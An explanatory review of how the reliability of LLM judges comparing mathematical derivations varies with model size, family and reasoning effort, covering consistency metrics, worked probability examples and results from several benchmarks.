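# How the reliability of LLM judges varies with model size and family when they compare mathematical derivations

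## What does it mean for a judge to compare two derivations reliably?

A large language model (LLM) is a computer program that has learned from a very large body of text to continue whatever text a user gives it. An LLM judge is such a model used to assess what other models have written. In mathematics, it usually assesses a derivation, a multi-step argument in which later steps depend on earlier ones, such as a proof or a worked solution to a competition problem. Human experts can mark derivations, but they are slow and expensive, so researchers and developers increasingly use models instead.

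*Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (Zheng, Chiang and colleagues, 2023) describes the main forms of LLM judging. In pairwise comparison, the judge receives a question and two answers, and picks the better one or declares a tie. In single-answer grading, it receives one answer and returns a score. Either prompt can also include a reference solution. *Can LLMs Reliably Grade Olympiad Proofs?* (Ospanov, Feng and colleagues, 2026) tested judges that received a problem and a candidate proof and returned a mark from 0 to 7. In one of two settings, the judges also received a reference solution and a marking scheme that assigns points to parts of the argument.

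People use judges' verdicts to rank models on leaderboards and, as *JudgeBench* (Tan, Zhuang and colleagues, 2024) points out, also to select answers and train models. In best-of-n selection, a model writes n solutions and the user keeps the one the judge rates highest. In training, a verdict becomes a reward, the number that the training procedure pushes the model to raise.

Judges differ in scale, family and reasoning effort, which are easy to confuse. Scale is the number of parameters, the adjustable numbers inside a model, so a "70B" judge has 70 billion of them. Larger judges are often also newer and better trained, and most commercial developers don't disclose parameter counts. A model family is a set of models from one developer that share training data, methods and usually a name, such as Alibaba's Qwen or Meta's Llama. Reasoning effort is how much working a model writes out before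 it commits to an answer, and many recent models let the user set it. Naik, Shabadi and colleagues (2026), in *Do We Need Frontier Models to Verify Mathematical Proofs?*, ran the same commercial models at low and high effort, whereas Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026), in *Reliability without Validity*, suppressed the written reasoning of seven of their 21 judges. The same model can therefore be a rather different judge in two studies.

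### Why a correct final answer is not enough

Suppose the problem is to find all real x with 6 − x − x² = 4, and a model submits this:

1. The left-hand side factors as (x + 3)(2 − x).
2. So (x + 3)(2 − x) = 4.
3. Therefore x + 3 = 4 or 2 − x = 4.
4. The first equation gives x = 1 and the second gives x = −2.
5. The solutions are 1 and −2.

Both solutions are right, and there are no others, but line 3 is invalid because a product of 4 does not force either factor to equal 4. The method gives the right solutions here only because the two factors always add up to 5, so when one is 4 the other is 1. With 6 on the right-hand side, the same method gives 3 and −4, while the true solutions are 0 and −1.

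A program that compares only final answers would pass this derivation, but a judge of derivations should prefer one that rearranges the equation to x² + x − 2 = 0 and factors it. *Hard2Verify* (2025), a benchmark for checking mathematics step by step, counts a step as incorrect if it relies in any way on an incorrect earlier step, even if its own computation is correct. Under this rule, lines 4 and 5 would also be incorrect because they depend on line 3.

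Models regularly reach correct answers through flawed reasoning. *Right Is Not Enough* (2025) collects olympiad solutions in which this happens, and *Curing Miracle Steps in LLM Mathematical Reasoning with Rubric Rewards* (2025) sorts the flaws into types. One type is numerical coincidence. For example, the answer to one problem is m + n, and two different pairs of values, 9 and 20 or 7 and 22, both add up to 29. Another type is the "miracle step". In one example, the model solves a wrong equation to get x = −827, then on the next line states the correct value, x = 73. Ospanov and colleagues note that many proof problems have no final answer to check.

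How far one can trust the labels in a test of judges depends on how correctness was decided. Each pair in *JudgeBench* contains one correct and one incorrect response, but Tan and colleagues decided which was correct by checking the responses against known answers. A mathematical response that reaches the right answer through flawed reasoning can therefore be labeled correct. Expert grading avoids that problem but introduces a smaller one, because experts disagree. On the 48 flawed olympiad solutions that Ospanov and colleagues assembled, two annotators gave exactly the same mark in 58% of cases and came within one point of each other in 85%.

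### Measuring a pairwise judge

Accuracy is the share of verdicts that correctly identify the better solution. It is easiest to define when exactly one of the two solutions is correct. If both are correct or both are wrong, deciding which is better requires a further rule about partial credit or style, and the share of such pairs in a test can change the overall accuracy considerably. *From Calculation to Adjudication* (2024), which tested judges on pairs of solutions to math problems, reports performance above 95% when both answers were correct and the worst performance when both were wrong.

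The order of the two solutions can also sway a judge, so careful studies show each pair in both orders. Position consistency is the share of pairs on which the judge prefers the same solution both times. Consistent accuracy is the share on which it picks the correct solution both times.

Take 100 pairs, each with one correct solution. A judge is right in both orders on 70 of them, wrong in both orders on 10, and changes its preference with the order on the remaining 20. On each of those 20 it is right once and wrong once. Out of 200 verdicts, then, 140 + 20 = 160 are right, which is an average accuracy of 80%. Position consistency is (70 + 10)/100, also 80%. Consistent accuracy is 70%. The three figures are tied together:

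consistent accuracy = average accuracy − ½ × (1 − position consistency)

With the numbers above, the formula gives 0.80 − ½ × 0.20 = 0.70. It also shows how much an average accuracy can leave out. The table below compares the judge from the example with four imaginary ones.

| Judge | Right twice | Wrong twice | Flips | Average accuracy | Position consistency | Consistent accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
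| The worked example | 70 | 10 | 20 | 80% | 80% | 70% |
| Never flips | 80 | 20 | 0 | 80% | 100% | 80% |
| Flips whenever it errs | 60 | 0 | 40 | 80% | 60% | 60% |
| Tosses a coin each time | 25 | 25 | 50 | 50% | 50% | 25% |
| Always picks the first solution | 0 | 0 | 100 | 50% | 0% | 0% |

Published scores differ in how they treat flips. Zheng and colleagues counted an inconsistent pair of verdicts as a tie. Tan and colleagues counted it as an error, but gave credit when the judge picked the correct response in one order and declared a tie in the other. Their scoring is therefore slightly more lenient than consistent accuracy as defined here.

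Repeat consistency concerns a different kind of wobble. LLMs usually choose their words partly at random, so the same judge can return different verdicts on the same input. Repeat consistency is the share of items on which it gives the same verdict every time. Naik and colleagues asked three times and required three identical verdicts. If a judge gives a particular verdict with probability p on each run, and there are only two possible verdicts, the chance that all three runs agree is

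p³ + (1 − p)³

which is 0.73 at p = 0.9 and 0.91 at p = 0.97. A judge that sticks to its usual verdict nine times out of ten thus fails the test on more than a quarter of its items. The number of runs matters as well: at p = 0.9, two runs agree 82% of the time and five runs only 59%. Norman and colleagues use the term "self-consistency", which is also Naik's term, for the agreement of individual runs with the majority verdict over three to five runs. Yagubyan (2026), in *The Coin Flip Judge?*, reports the share of 50 runs that depart from the most common verdict. None of these numbers can be set side by side without conversion.

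Conversion is also awkward because the formula applies to one item at a time, and p differs between items. If half the items have p = 1 and half have p = 0.8, the average p is 0.9, but three runs agree on 76% of items, slightly more than the 73% implied by the average. Real judges' consistency seems to vary across items in this way. Yagubyan found that 14 of 29 tasks were almost perfectly stable, with 2.9% of runs departing from the majority, compared with 23.6% on the other 15.

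Randomness also affects position consistency. A judge with no position bias that picks the correct solution with probability 0.9 in either order will prefer the same solution in both orders only 0.9² + 0.1² = 82% of the time. Measuring how much of a judge's inconsistency comes from the order therefore requires repeating the question without swapping the solutions. *Judging the Judges* (Shi, Ma and colleagues, 2025) measures repetition stability and position consistency separately, as well as which position a judge tends to favour.

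The judge in the last row of the table always picks whichever solution comes first. It gives the same verdict every time it sees the same pair in the same order, so its repeat consistency is perfect, but its verdicts carry no information about the mathematics. Norman and colleagues found milder versions of this problem among judges in actual use. Swapping the order of the solutions exposes this judge, but it would not expose one that always picks the longer solution. That judge passes both the repeat test and the swap test, and only comparing its verdicts with the correct ones reveals that it is judging by length.

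*Pair Difficulty Matters* (Brocai and Becker, 2026) argues that how much a flip should count against a judge depends on how far apart the two items are in strength. It uses the Bradley–Terry model, in which every item has a strength θ and A beats B with probability 1/(1 + e^−(θ_A − θ_B)). A strength gap of 0.2 makes this probability 55%, and a gap of 3 makes it 95%. Flips on close pairs are therefore expected and do little harm to a ranking built from many comparisons, while flips on distant pairs are real errors. In the paper's tests on school texts and student essays, consistency on the quarter of pairs furthest apart correlated at 0.90 with how well the judge's ranking matched the human one. For consistency over all pairs, the correlation was 0.56, which was not statistically significant with only 12 data points.

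Brocai and Becker expect the issue to matter less for verifiable mathematics with well-separated candidates, where close pairs are rare. That seems right for solutions with different answers. But a sound proof and a copy of it with one hidden flaw look nearly identical, even though only one is correct. A judge may well flip its verdict on such a pair as it would on a close one, and the flip matters because it can mean choosing the flawed proof.

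A judge comparing three or more solutions is transitive if, whenever it prefers A to B and B to C, it also prefers A to C. *TrustJudge* (Wang, Song and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes two ways to fail. The judge may prefer A to B and B to C but not A to C, or it may call A and B equal and B and C equal but still pick a winner between A and C. The first failure is a problem for best-of-n selection, because if the judge prefers C to A, the winner can depend on which comparison comes first. *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?* (2025) measures intransitivity by the smallest number of verdicts that would have to change to produce a consistent ranking, with ties allowed, which is one for a three-way cycle.

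The second failure is often harmless. The differences between A and B and between B and C may each be too small for the judge to detect, while the difference between A and C is large enough. Nearly all the violations that Brocai and Becker observed were of this kind, and the share of full cycles was 0.0% for every judge on both sets of texts. This may not hold for derivations, because their texts differed in readability and essay quality, whereas proofs can fail in ways that do not lie on one scale.

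The last measure, agreement between judges, is the share of items on which two judges reach the same verdict. Raw agreement overstates reliability because judges sometimes agree by chance. Cohen's kappa corrects for this: κ = (p_o − p_e)/(1 − p_e). Here p_o is the raw agreement, and p_e is how often the two judges would agree by luck alone, given how often each returns each verdict. Yagubyan's two OpenAI judges preferred the same response on 22 of 29 tasks (76%), with a kappa of 0.51, which implies that about half of all verdicts would have matched by chance. Only three of the 29 tasks were mathematical.

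High agreement between judges is weak evidence of accuracy. Two judges that are each right on 80% of pairs, and whose errors are independent, will agree on 0.8² + 0.2² = 68% of them. If they agree on 90%, they are making many of the same mistakes. Shared training data could cause this, which is one reason to be careful when judges from the same family agree.

### From single-proof verdicts to a preference

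Much of the best evidence on full proofs comes from judges that read one proof at a time and return "correct" or "incorrect". Naik and colleagues score such judges by balanced accuracy, the mean of the share of correct proofs accepted and the share of flawed proofs rejected. The averaging guards against lopsided test sets. If 80 of 100 proofs are flawed, a judge that rejects everything is right 80% of the time, but its balanced accuracy is 50%. (In their paper a "false negative" is a flawed proof that the judge accepts, the reverse of what some readers will expect.)

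Such a judge can also compare. Give it a correct proof and a flawed one separately, and prefer whichever it accepts. Suppose it accepts 90% of correct proofs and rejects 75% of flawed ones, and that the two verdicts are independent:

- It accepts the correct proof and rejects the flawed one with probability 0.9 × 0.75 = 67.5%, and orders the pair rightly.
- It accepts both (0.9 × 0.25 = 22.5%) or rejects both (0.1 × 0.75 = 7.5%), which is a tie in 30% of cases.
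- It rejects the correct proof and accepts the flawed one with probability 0.1 × 0.25 = 2.5%, and reverses the order.

If a coin toss breaks the ties, the judge is right in 67.5% + 15% = 82.5% of cases. Its balanced accuracy, (90% + 75%)/2, is also 82.5%.

If a judge accepts a share a of correct proofs and rejects a share r of flawed ones, its verdicts on the two proofs in a pair are independent, and ties count as half right, then its pairwise accuracy is ar + ½[a(1 − r) + (1 − a)r], which simplifies to (a + r)/2. Without independence, the shares of right, tied and reversed pairs can change, but the pairwise accuracy stays the same. If the judge tends to be lenient or strict towards both proofs of the same problem, ties become more common and reversals rarer. At one extreme, 65% of pairs are right, 35% are tied and none are reversed. At the other, the shares are 75%, 15% and 10%. Pairwise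 accuracy is 82.5% in both cases. The equality holds only if the proofs in the pairs are representative of those on which a and r were measured, so it would fail for a test that drew most of its pairs from a few hard problems.

A judge that sees both solutions at once may do better or worse than one that scores each separately. It can notice where the derivations diverge and look there for the error, but a fluent wrong argument can also lead it to doubt the right one. Wang and colleagues measured how often a judge's single scores conflict with its own pairwise verdicts, using general questions that were mostly not mathematical. With Llama-3.1-70B as judge and a five-point scale, the two conflicted on 23.3% of pairs. Part of that is due to coarse scoring, since two responses that both receive a 4 count as a conflict whenever the direct comparison picks a winner. When they took a probability-weighted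 average over a finer scale, the rate fell to 14.9%, which is still about one pair in seven.

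## Do larger judges pick the correct derivation more often?

Larger judges generally pick the correct derivation more often, but smaller ones beat them often enough that parameter count is a poor guide when choosing between two judges. The most direct evidence comes from *From Calculation to Adjudication* (first posted in 2024, published in 2025), which tested three model families, at two or three sizes each, on the same pairs of solutions. Its models date from 2024 and newer ones solve much harder problems, so its comparisons between sizes are now more useful than its absolute scores.

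Eight models served as both candidates and judges: Qwen 2.5 at 7B, 14B and 72B, Gemma 2 at 2B, 9B and 27B, and Llama 3.1 at 8B and 70B. (These are the models in the paper's results tables; its prose lists a partly different set.) Each wrote step-by-step solutions to 1,319 grade-school word problems from GSM8K, 254 multiple-choice questions from AQUA-RAT, and 1,516 competition problems from the two hardest levels of the MATH dataset. Every model then judged all 36 pairings of candidates, including pairings of a model with itself, and saw each pair in both orders. The reported score is the average over the two orders, so a judge that changes its choice when the order is swapped still gets half credit.

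The judge had four possible verdicts: both solutions are correct, both are wrong, only the first is correct, or only the second is. On pairs with exactly one correct solution, a judge that guesses evenly among the four is right 25% of the time, and a judge that always answers "both correct" is never right. Over all pairs, however, always answering "both correct" scores fairly well, because both solutions often are. Accuracy over all pairs can therefore be misleading. Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.1 8B had nearly the same accuracy over all MATH pairs (50.4% and 51.0%), but on the pairs with exactly one correct solution, Gemma 2 2B scored 22.6% and Llama 3.1 8B scored 60.7%.

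The table below covers only pairs with exactly one correct solution. The last column gives the share of MATH problems each judge solves on its own.

| Judge | MATH pairs | GSM8K pairs | AQUA-RAT pairs | MATH problems solved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 57.8% | 56.2% | 47.1% | 60.3% |
| Qwen 2.5 14B | 79.6% | 76.9% | 69.2% | 64.5% |
| Qwen 2.5 72B | 70.2% | 64.1% | 57.1% | 73.9% |
| Gemma 2 2B | 22.6% | 27.8% | 24.1% | 7.2% |
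| Gemma 2 9B | 61.0% | 58.1% | 54.4% | 31.3% |
| Gemma 2 27B | 41.8% | 52.3% | 44.4% | 38.8% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 60.7% | 59.3% | 52.9% | 20.7% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 71.9% | 78.2% | 66.4% | 47.1% |

The smallest model in each family is the worst judge on all three collections. The largest is the best only in the Llama family, which has just two sizes. Qwen 2.5 72B trails the 14B model by 9 to 13 points, and Gemma 2 27B trails the 9B model by 6 to 19. These reversals are unlikely to be sampling noise, since they appear in all three collections. But the researchers used a single judging prompt, and a model's unusual response to that prompt would also appear in all three.

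One such quirk is how often a judge names a single winner. Qwen 2.5 14B did so in 43.0% of all its verdicts and Qwen 2.5 72B in 39.4%. Naming a winner can only be right when exactly one solution is correct, which is true of a minority of pairs, so the 3.6-point gap could be larger on those pairs. The study's averages imply that the two candidates gave different answers on roughly 40% of pairs. If all the 14B model's extra winners fell on pairs with one correct solution and were right, they would account for nine points or more, which is most of its lead. The 72B model may therefore be just as good at telling right from wrong but more inclined to call both solutions correct. Gemma 2 27B was instead inclined to call both wrong, which it did in 16.0% of its verdicts, compared with 5.6% to 8.4% for the three other large judges. A prompt that forced a choice would show how much of each reversal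 remains.

Skill at solving doesn't explain the order either. Qwen 2.5 72B and Gemma 2 27B are the best solvers in their families, but neither is the best judge. Llama 3.1 8B solves a fifth of the MATH problems and Qwen 2.5 7B solves three fifths, yet the Llama model judges MATH pairs slightly better. The study also fitted a linear regression for each large judge, predicting its accuracy from the solving scores of the judge and the two candidates. The regressions explained 85% to 93% of the variance, but they are limited evidence that good solvers make good judges. Each covers one judge, whose own solving score takes only three values (one per collection), so much of the explanatory power probably comes from the candidates' scores.

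*SLMJury* (2026), which tested judges grading one solution at a time, likewise found that larger judges within a family are generally more accurate. On GSM8K, however, most judges above 3B parameters already exceed 95% accuracy, which leaves little room for larger ones to do better.

### Do judges follow the argument or favour the stronger writer?

*From Calculation to Adjudication* finds that a judge's accuracy depends heavily on which model wrote the correct solution. In the examples below, the judge is Llama 3.1 70B and exactly one solution in each pair is correct. The gap is the solving score of the model that wrote the correct solution minus the other model's score.

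| Correct solution by | Wrong solution by | Collection | Gap (points) | Judge right | Samples |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 14B | Gemma 2 2B | MATH | +57.4 | 94.6% | 1,655 |
| Qwen 2.5 72B | Qwen 2.5 7B | AQUA-RAT | +8.3 | 62.5% | 64 |
| Qwen 2.5 72B | Qwen 2.5 72B | MATH | 0 | 49.5% | 206 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | Qwen 2.5 14B | AQUA-RAT | −7.1 | 42.3% | 26 |
| Gemma 2 27B | Qwen 2.5 14B | AQUA-RAT | −15.0 | 15.0% | 20 |
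| Gemma 2 2B | Llama 3.1 70B | MATH | −40.0 | 14.5% | 62 |

The researchers chose the top and bottom rows because they were extremes, and some of the samples are tiny. But the pattern holds across all pairings for the four largest judges, with a squared correlation between gap and accuracy above 0.78. The researchers conclude that judges favour the stronger candidate even when it is wrong, and suggest that stronger models write more convincingly.

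The researchers trained simple classifiers to predict a judge's verdict from surface features of the two solutions. The features were either the words used or the sequences of grammatical categories, such as noun or verb, without the words themselves. The classifiers matched the judge's verdict 69% to 76% of the time, which the paper takes as a sign that judges decide largely independently of the reasoning.

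Surface features predict the large judges' verdicts less well than the classifier's accuracy suggests. The four large judges returned "both correct" in 50% to 55% of their verdicts, so a classifier that always predicts "both correct" would be right that often, and the surface features add about 15 to 26 points. The words of a solution also reveal which problem it solves, so a classifier can learn that an easy problem usually leads to "both correct" even if the judge ignored style. And if correct derivations tend to look different from wrong ones, even a perfect judge's verdicts would be partly predictable from surface features. A sharper test would use only pairs with exactly one correct solution and check whether surface features predict the judge's mistakes.

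Factors other than style could also explain why judges appear to favour the stronger candidate. In the last row of the table, the judge is the same model that wrote the wrong solution, so whatever misled it as a solver may well mislead it again as a judge. It may also favour its own work. Gemma 2 2B solves only 7% of these problems, and some of its right answers are probably lucky. In those cases, a judge that followed the argument closely would call both solutions wrong, and the scoring would count this as an error. An accuracy of 14.5% therefore doesn't mean that the judge picked the wrong solution in the other 85.5% of cases.

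Still, a judge that relied only on the quality of the argument should not drop from 95% to 15% when the writers change, and differences between problems seem unlikely to explain all of that drop. A judge that cannot settle the mathematics would even be sensible to rely partly on how competent the writer seems, since the stronger model is usually right.

Judges' tendency to favor the stronger model does little harm when the aim is to rank models. The large judges consistently chose more solutions from the better model of a pair, and the 7B to 9B judges did so in over 90% of pairings. The tendency is much less useful for choosing between two derivations, because a judge that always chose the stronger model's answer would only match that model's accuracy. Keeping whichever answer the judge preferred beat the better candidate by an average of 0.9 points with Qwen 2.5 14B as judge and 0.3 with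 Llama 3.1 70B. A majority vote among the two candidates' answers and the judge's own answer did at least as well on average for every large judge.

### Two solutions from the same model

Tan and colleagues built JudgeBench from pairs of answers that were both written by GPT-4o. They had it answer each question several times, kept the questions it sometimes got right and sometimes got wrong, and paired a right answer with a wrong one. They gave three reasons for using a single model: a weaker model's mistakes can be too easy to spot, different models have recognisable styles, and judges often favour their own model's answers.

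*Advancing Multimodal Judge Models through a Capability-Oriented Benchmark and MCTS-Driven Data Generation* (2026) independently supports this design with problems that involve images. It reports that judges are much worse at telling correct from incorrect reasoning when both come from the same model and have a similar length and style. Most judges scored between 50% and 70% on the paper's pairs of reasoning chains.

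JudgeBench has 350 pairs, of which 56 are mathematical and come mainly from competitions. Unlike the four-way test, JudgeBench gives no credit for a flip. The table shows the mathematics scores for judge series with more than one size. The Llama judges are general-purpose models that first write their own answer and then compare the two responses. The others had extra training to judge or score responses.

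| Series | Smallest | Next | Largest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 | 8B: 44.6% | 70B: 60.7% | 405B: 69.6% |
| Skywork judges, built on Llama 3.1 | 8B: 73.2% | | 70B: 73.2% |
| JudgeLM | 7B: 32.1% | 13B: 28.6% | 33B: 33.9% |
| InternLM2 reward models | 7B: 71.4% | | 20B: 66.1% |

The Llama series gives the clearest comparison of scale here. Accuracy rises with each increase in size, from 25 correct pairs out of 56 to 34 and then 39. The 14-pair gap between the smallest and largest models is hard to attribute to chance, but the five-pair gap between 70B and 405B could easily be chance. In the specially trained series, size makes no visible difference. The 8B Skywork judge gets as many pairs right as the 70B version, and two more than the general-purpose 405B Llama model.

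The commercial models, whose sizes are undisclosed, fit the trend. GPT-4o mini scored 69.6% and GPT-4o 75.0%, while Gemini 1.5 Flash scored 50.0% and Gemini 1.5 Pro 64.3%. Models that reason at length before answering scored higher still. Even on its lowest reasoning setting, o3-mini scored 83.9%.

Llama 3.1 8B's score of 44.6% is below the paper's random baseline of 50%, but a judge that tosses a coin for each verdict would get only 25% under this scoring. The model could therefore have some ability to tell the solutions apart and lose credit when its verdicts flip.

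Tan and colleagues also asked four of the models to solve the problems. In mathematics, all four did better as judges than as solvers. The margin was largest for the weakest solver, Gemini 1.5 Pro, which solved 37.5% of the problems and judged 64.3% of the pairs correctly. Judging is a different task from solving, since a judge has only two options and can compare them, but the results suggest that a model can find an error in a solution to a problem it would get wrong itself.

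Taking all the answers from one model can put that model at a disadvantage as a judge, because the pairs come from questions it answers unreliably. Over all subjects, Claude 3.5 Sonnet's accuracy as a judge fell from 64.3% on the main set to 44.8% on a second set that Tan and colleagues built from its own answers. GPT-4o, which wrote the answers in the main set, is presumably at a similar disadvantage there.

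### Formal proofs with planted errors

Formal proofs avoid the uncertainty of labels based on final answers. In Lean, a programming language for mathematics, a program called a type checker accepts a proof only if every step follows. *FormalRewardBench* (Ulusan, Akbudak and colleagues, 2026) contains 250 pairs, each with a valid Lean proof of an olympiad-level problem and a flawed attempt. The judge has to pick the valid proof both when it is shown first and when it is shown second.

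They produced the flawed attempts in five ways, with 50 pairs for each:

- Claude Opus 4.5 made one small change to a valid proof, such as swapping one hypothesis for another.
- It added comments to a failed proof that justify the faulty reasoning.
- It wrote Python code in place of a Lean proof.
- It wrote a proof containing a mistake typical of language models.
- It wrote a long, sophisticated-looking proof that fails.

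The type checker rejected every flawed attempt except the Python ones, which it cannot check. The Python pairs hardly test mathematics, because a judge only has to notice that one attempt is in the wrong language. The last column below therefore averages only the other four types.

| Judge | One change | Comments | Python | Typical mistake | Long proof | Average without Python |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
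| Claude Opus 4.5 | 46% | 52% | 72% | 50% | 60% | 52.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 42% | 32% | 56% | 42% | 42% | 39.5% |
| GPT-5.2 | 26% | 40% | 38% | 46% | 36% | 37.0% |
| Selene-1-70B | 44% | 44% | 96% | 18% | 20% | 31.5% |
| LMUnit-72B | 32% | 24% | 94% | 12% | 22% | 22.5% |
| Skywork-Critic-70B | 22% | 10% | 80% | 6% | 10% | 12.0% |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-32B | 32% | 44% | 94% | 14% | 4% | 23.5% |
| Gödel-Prover-V2-32B | 8% | 28% | 46% | 18% | 22% | 19.0% |
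| CompassJudger-14B | 28% | 34% | 100% | 12% | 2% | 19.0% |
| RISE-Judge-7B | 16% | 40% | 96% | 8% | 0% | 16.0% |

Selene, LMUnit, Skywork-Critic, CompassJudger and RISE-Judge were trained specifically as judges, and the Python pairs inflate their overall scores. CompassJudger-14B scores 35.2% overall, close to GPT-5.2's 39.7%, but without the Python pairs it scores 19.0% and GPT-5.2 scores 37.0%. On long flawed proofs, CompassJudger-14B picks correctly in both presentation orders on one pair in fifty.

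Three model series in the full results come in two sizes, and the larger model scores higher in each. CompassJudger goes from 30.8% at 7B to 35.2% at 14B, and Skywork-Critic from 22.0% at 8B to 25.6% at 70B. These gaps are 11 and 9 pairs out of 250, so either could be due to chance. Gödel-Prover-V2, which was trained to write Lean proofs, goes from 0.4% at 8B to 24.4% at 32B, but the larger version still does no better than deciding each verdict by coin toss.

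Differences in training often affect scores more than differences in size. Con-J-Qwen2-7B, which was trained specifically as a judge, scored 42.8% overall, while the general-purpose Qwen2.5-72B scored 27.6% with ten times the parameters. Ulusan and colleagues conclude that the training objective matters more than scale. That is plausible, but the Python pairs may account for part of Con-J's lead, as they do for other trained judges. Models built to write proofs scored worst as a group. The paper attributes this to training on valid proofs only, which gave them little practice in recognising bad ones.

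The pairs with one change come closest to testing whether a judge follows the argument, because the two proofs share their length, style and nearly all their text. Claude Opus 4.5 picked the valid proof both times on 46% of these pairs, and Selene-1-70B did so on 44%. Across all five types of pairs, Opus was right in 77% of its individual verdicts and Selene in only 55%. Selene compares better with Opus when both verdicts must be correct, largely because it rarely changes its answer.

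Two features of the test complicate the comparison. Claude Opus 4.5, the best judge, also wrote or edited the flawed attempts, which could help it recognise them. Lean errors are often type mismatches or misused tactics (the commands that carry out proof steps), so a judge can miss them and still follow an argument in ordinary mathematical prose. Anyone who only needs to know whether a Lean proof is valid can run the type checker instead.

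### When both solutions are right

A judge can't use correctness to choose between two valid derivations. Some comparisons of supposedly valid derivations also contain errors that went unnoticed because the researchers checked only that both final answers were right. In *The Weakest Link*, Zimmer, Ji and colleagues (2026) used a 32B judge to compare solutions by small models that they had trained in different ways. Both solutions in each pair reached the right answer, and a solution won only if the judge preferred it in both presentation orders. The prompt asked about clarity, rigour, quality of explanation and completeness.

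In one example, a 300-foot whale has four 45-inch remoras attached, and the problem is to find the remoras' combined length as a percentage of the whale's. The remoras measure 15 feet in total, so the answer is 15/300, or 5%. One model instead added the remoras' length to the whale's, divided 15 by 315 to get 4.76%, and rounded this to 5%. The judge rejected that solution and explained why. This pair has a correct verdict because one derivation is invalid. When both derivations are valid, the judge's verdict under the same prompt is a preference about exposition, so a single win rate mixes judgments of correctness with preferences about exposition.

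The evidence that people agree with this judge is also limited. To support the pairwise verdicts, Zimmer and colleagues cite a human check of 60 verdicts from a separate task, in which the judge looked for errors in one solution at a time. The annotator agreed with all 60, which is compatible with a true disagreement rate of up to about 5%. The check doesn't measure how often people would share the judge's preference between two sound solutions. The study also used only one judge, so it can't show whether reliability varies with size.

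*To Reason or to Fabricate* (2026) varies the judge model. It pairs correct reasoning with a counterpart written with the help of a hint, and uses Gemini 3.1 Pro to label the better one. Small judges were close to random guessing when they assessed each solution separately, but were more stable when they compared the two. Verdicts count as correct if they match the labels from Gemini, a much stronger model, so any bias Gemini has toward a certain style becomes part of the standard.

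*ProofJudge* (Caldwell, 2026) measures how often a judge agrees with human reviewers at Mathlib, the largest library of mathematics in Lean. Contributors submit proofs, and reviewers may send them back for revision even when the type checker accepts them. Caldwell collected 218 pairs, each containing an initial version and the version the library eventually accepted. The judge, which could search the library, scored each version alone on five qualities, including clear structure and good use of existing results. It counted as agreeing with the reviewers if it gave the accepted version the higher score, so its preference came from two separate scores rather than a direct comparison.

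| Judge | Agreement with reviewers | 95% interval | Cost per pair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 80.8% | 73.6–88.2% | $1.392 |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 75.2% | 69.3–81.2% | $0.186 |
| Muse Glimmer 30B | 70.2% | 63.4–77.3% | $0.140 |
| Inkling Small | 69.3% | 60.2–77.8% | $0.126 |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 68.7% | 60.6–77.1% | $0.136 |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 63.5% | 56.0–71.6% | $0.029 |

All six judges did clearly better than chance. The most expensive was the best and the cheapest was the worst, but price is only a rough proxy for size, and the intervals of neighbouring judges overlap. Claude Sonnet 5 may also have had an advantage, because Caldwell used it to select pairs with significant differences between versions, and it may have selected the kinds of difference it detects most easily.

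Agreement with reviewers is a reasonable standard for a library, but not necessarily for other uses. In one pair, the initial version reproved a result already in Mathlib, and the accepted version replaced the whole argument with a one-line citation of that result. Every judge marked the initial version down, as the reviewers had. A student who wanted to know why the result holds might well prefer the longer proof.

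## Do larger judges keep to their preference when the order is swapped or the question repeated?

Larger judges usually change their preference less often when the two answers are swapped. The difference is clearest between models with 7B or 8B parameters and those with 32B or more. A newer judge can also be more consistent than an older one several times its size. There is much less evidence on whether size helps a judge give the same verdict when a question is repeated, or rank several answers without contradicting itself. Most of the figures come from general questions with some mathematics mixed in, and the judges date from 2025 or earlier.

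### Swapping the order

Shi and colleagues collected over 150,000 verdicts from 15 judges on two sets of questions, MT-Bench and DevBench, and an appendix adds seven open models. MT-Bench has ten questions in each of eight categories, including mathematics. DevBench covers software design and has no mathematics. On MT-Bench, every judge compared the answers of 30 models with those of one fixed opponent, Vicuna 13B, an early open model, so only 300 of the 2,400 pairs per judge were mathematical.

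The researchers also put some of the pairs to each judge three times in the same order. Their repetition stability is the average share of runs that returned the most common verdict. It allows a rough estimate of how many flips come from randomness and how many from the order. Suppose a judge gives its usual verdict with probability p, and only two verdicts are possible. Its expected repetition stability over three runs is 1 − p(1 − p), and two separate runs agree with probability 1 − 2p(1 − p). A judge that ignores the order should therefore have

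position consistency = 2 × repetition stability − 1

The relation also holds for averages over pairs with different values of p. The table applies it to the open judges that come in several sizes and to GPT-4o. "Expected" is the position consistency that randomness alone would produce.

| Judge | MT-Bench: stability | Expected | Observed | DevBench: stability | Expected | Observed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
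| Qwen 2.5 7B | 87% | 74% | 55% | 93% | 86% | 54% |
| Qwen 2.5 Coder 32B | 91% | 82% | 74% | 92% | 84% | 81% |
| Qwen 2.5 72B | 94% | 88% | 77% | 93% | 86% | 81% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | – | – | 69% | 79% | 58% | 47% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 96% | 92% | 80% | 99% | 98% | 89% |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 93% | 86% | 77% | 94% | 88% | 79% |
| GPT-4o | 100% | 100% | 76% | 98% | 96% | 80% |

(Llama 3.1 8B failed to return a usable verdict on a quarter of its MT-Bench prompts. The failures seem to count against its stability, so the table leaves that figure out.)

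In the Qwen series, larger judges keep their preference after a swap more often, mostly because order affects them less. On DevBench, the 7B and 72B models repeat their verdicts equally often, but the 7B model keeps its preference after a swap on 54% of pairs and the 72B model on 81%. On MT-Bench, the shortfall from the expected figure shrinks from 19 points to 11. These estimates are rough because only a sample of pairs was repeated and judges could declare ties on one of the two sets. On MT-Bench, GPT-4o gave nearly the same verdicts when questions were repeated but changed its preference on 24% of pairs after a swap, so randomness can't explain those changes.

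The table shows no sign that more parameters help beyond about 70B. Llama 3.3 70B is more consistent than Llama 3.1 405B on both sets, but it is also newer, so this comparison can't separate the effect of training from that of size.

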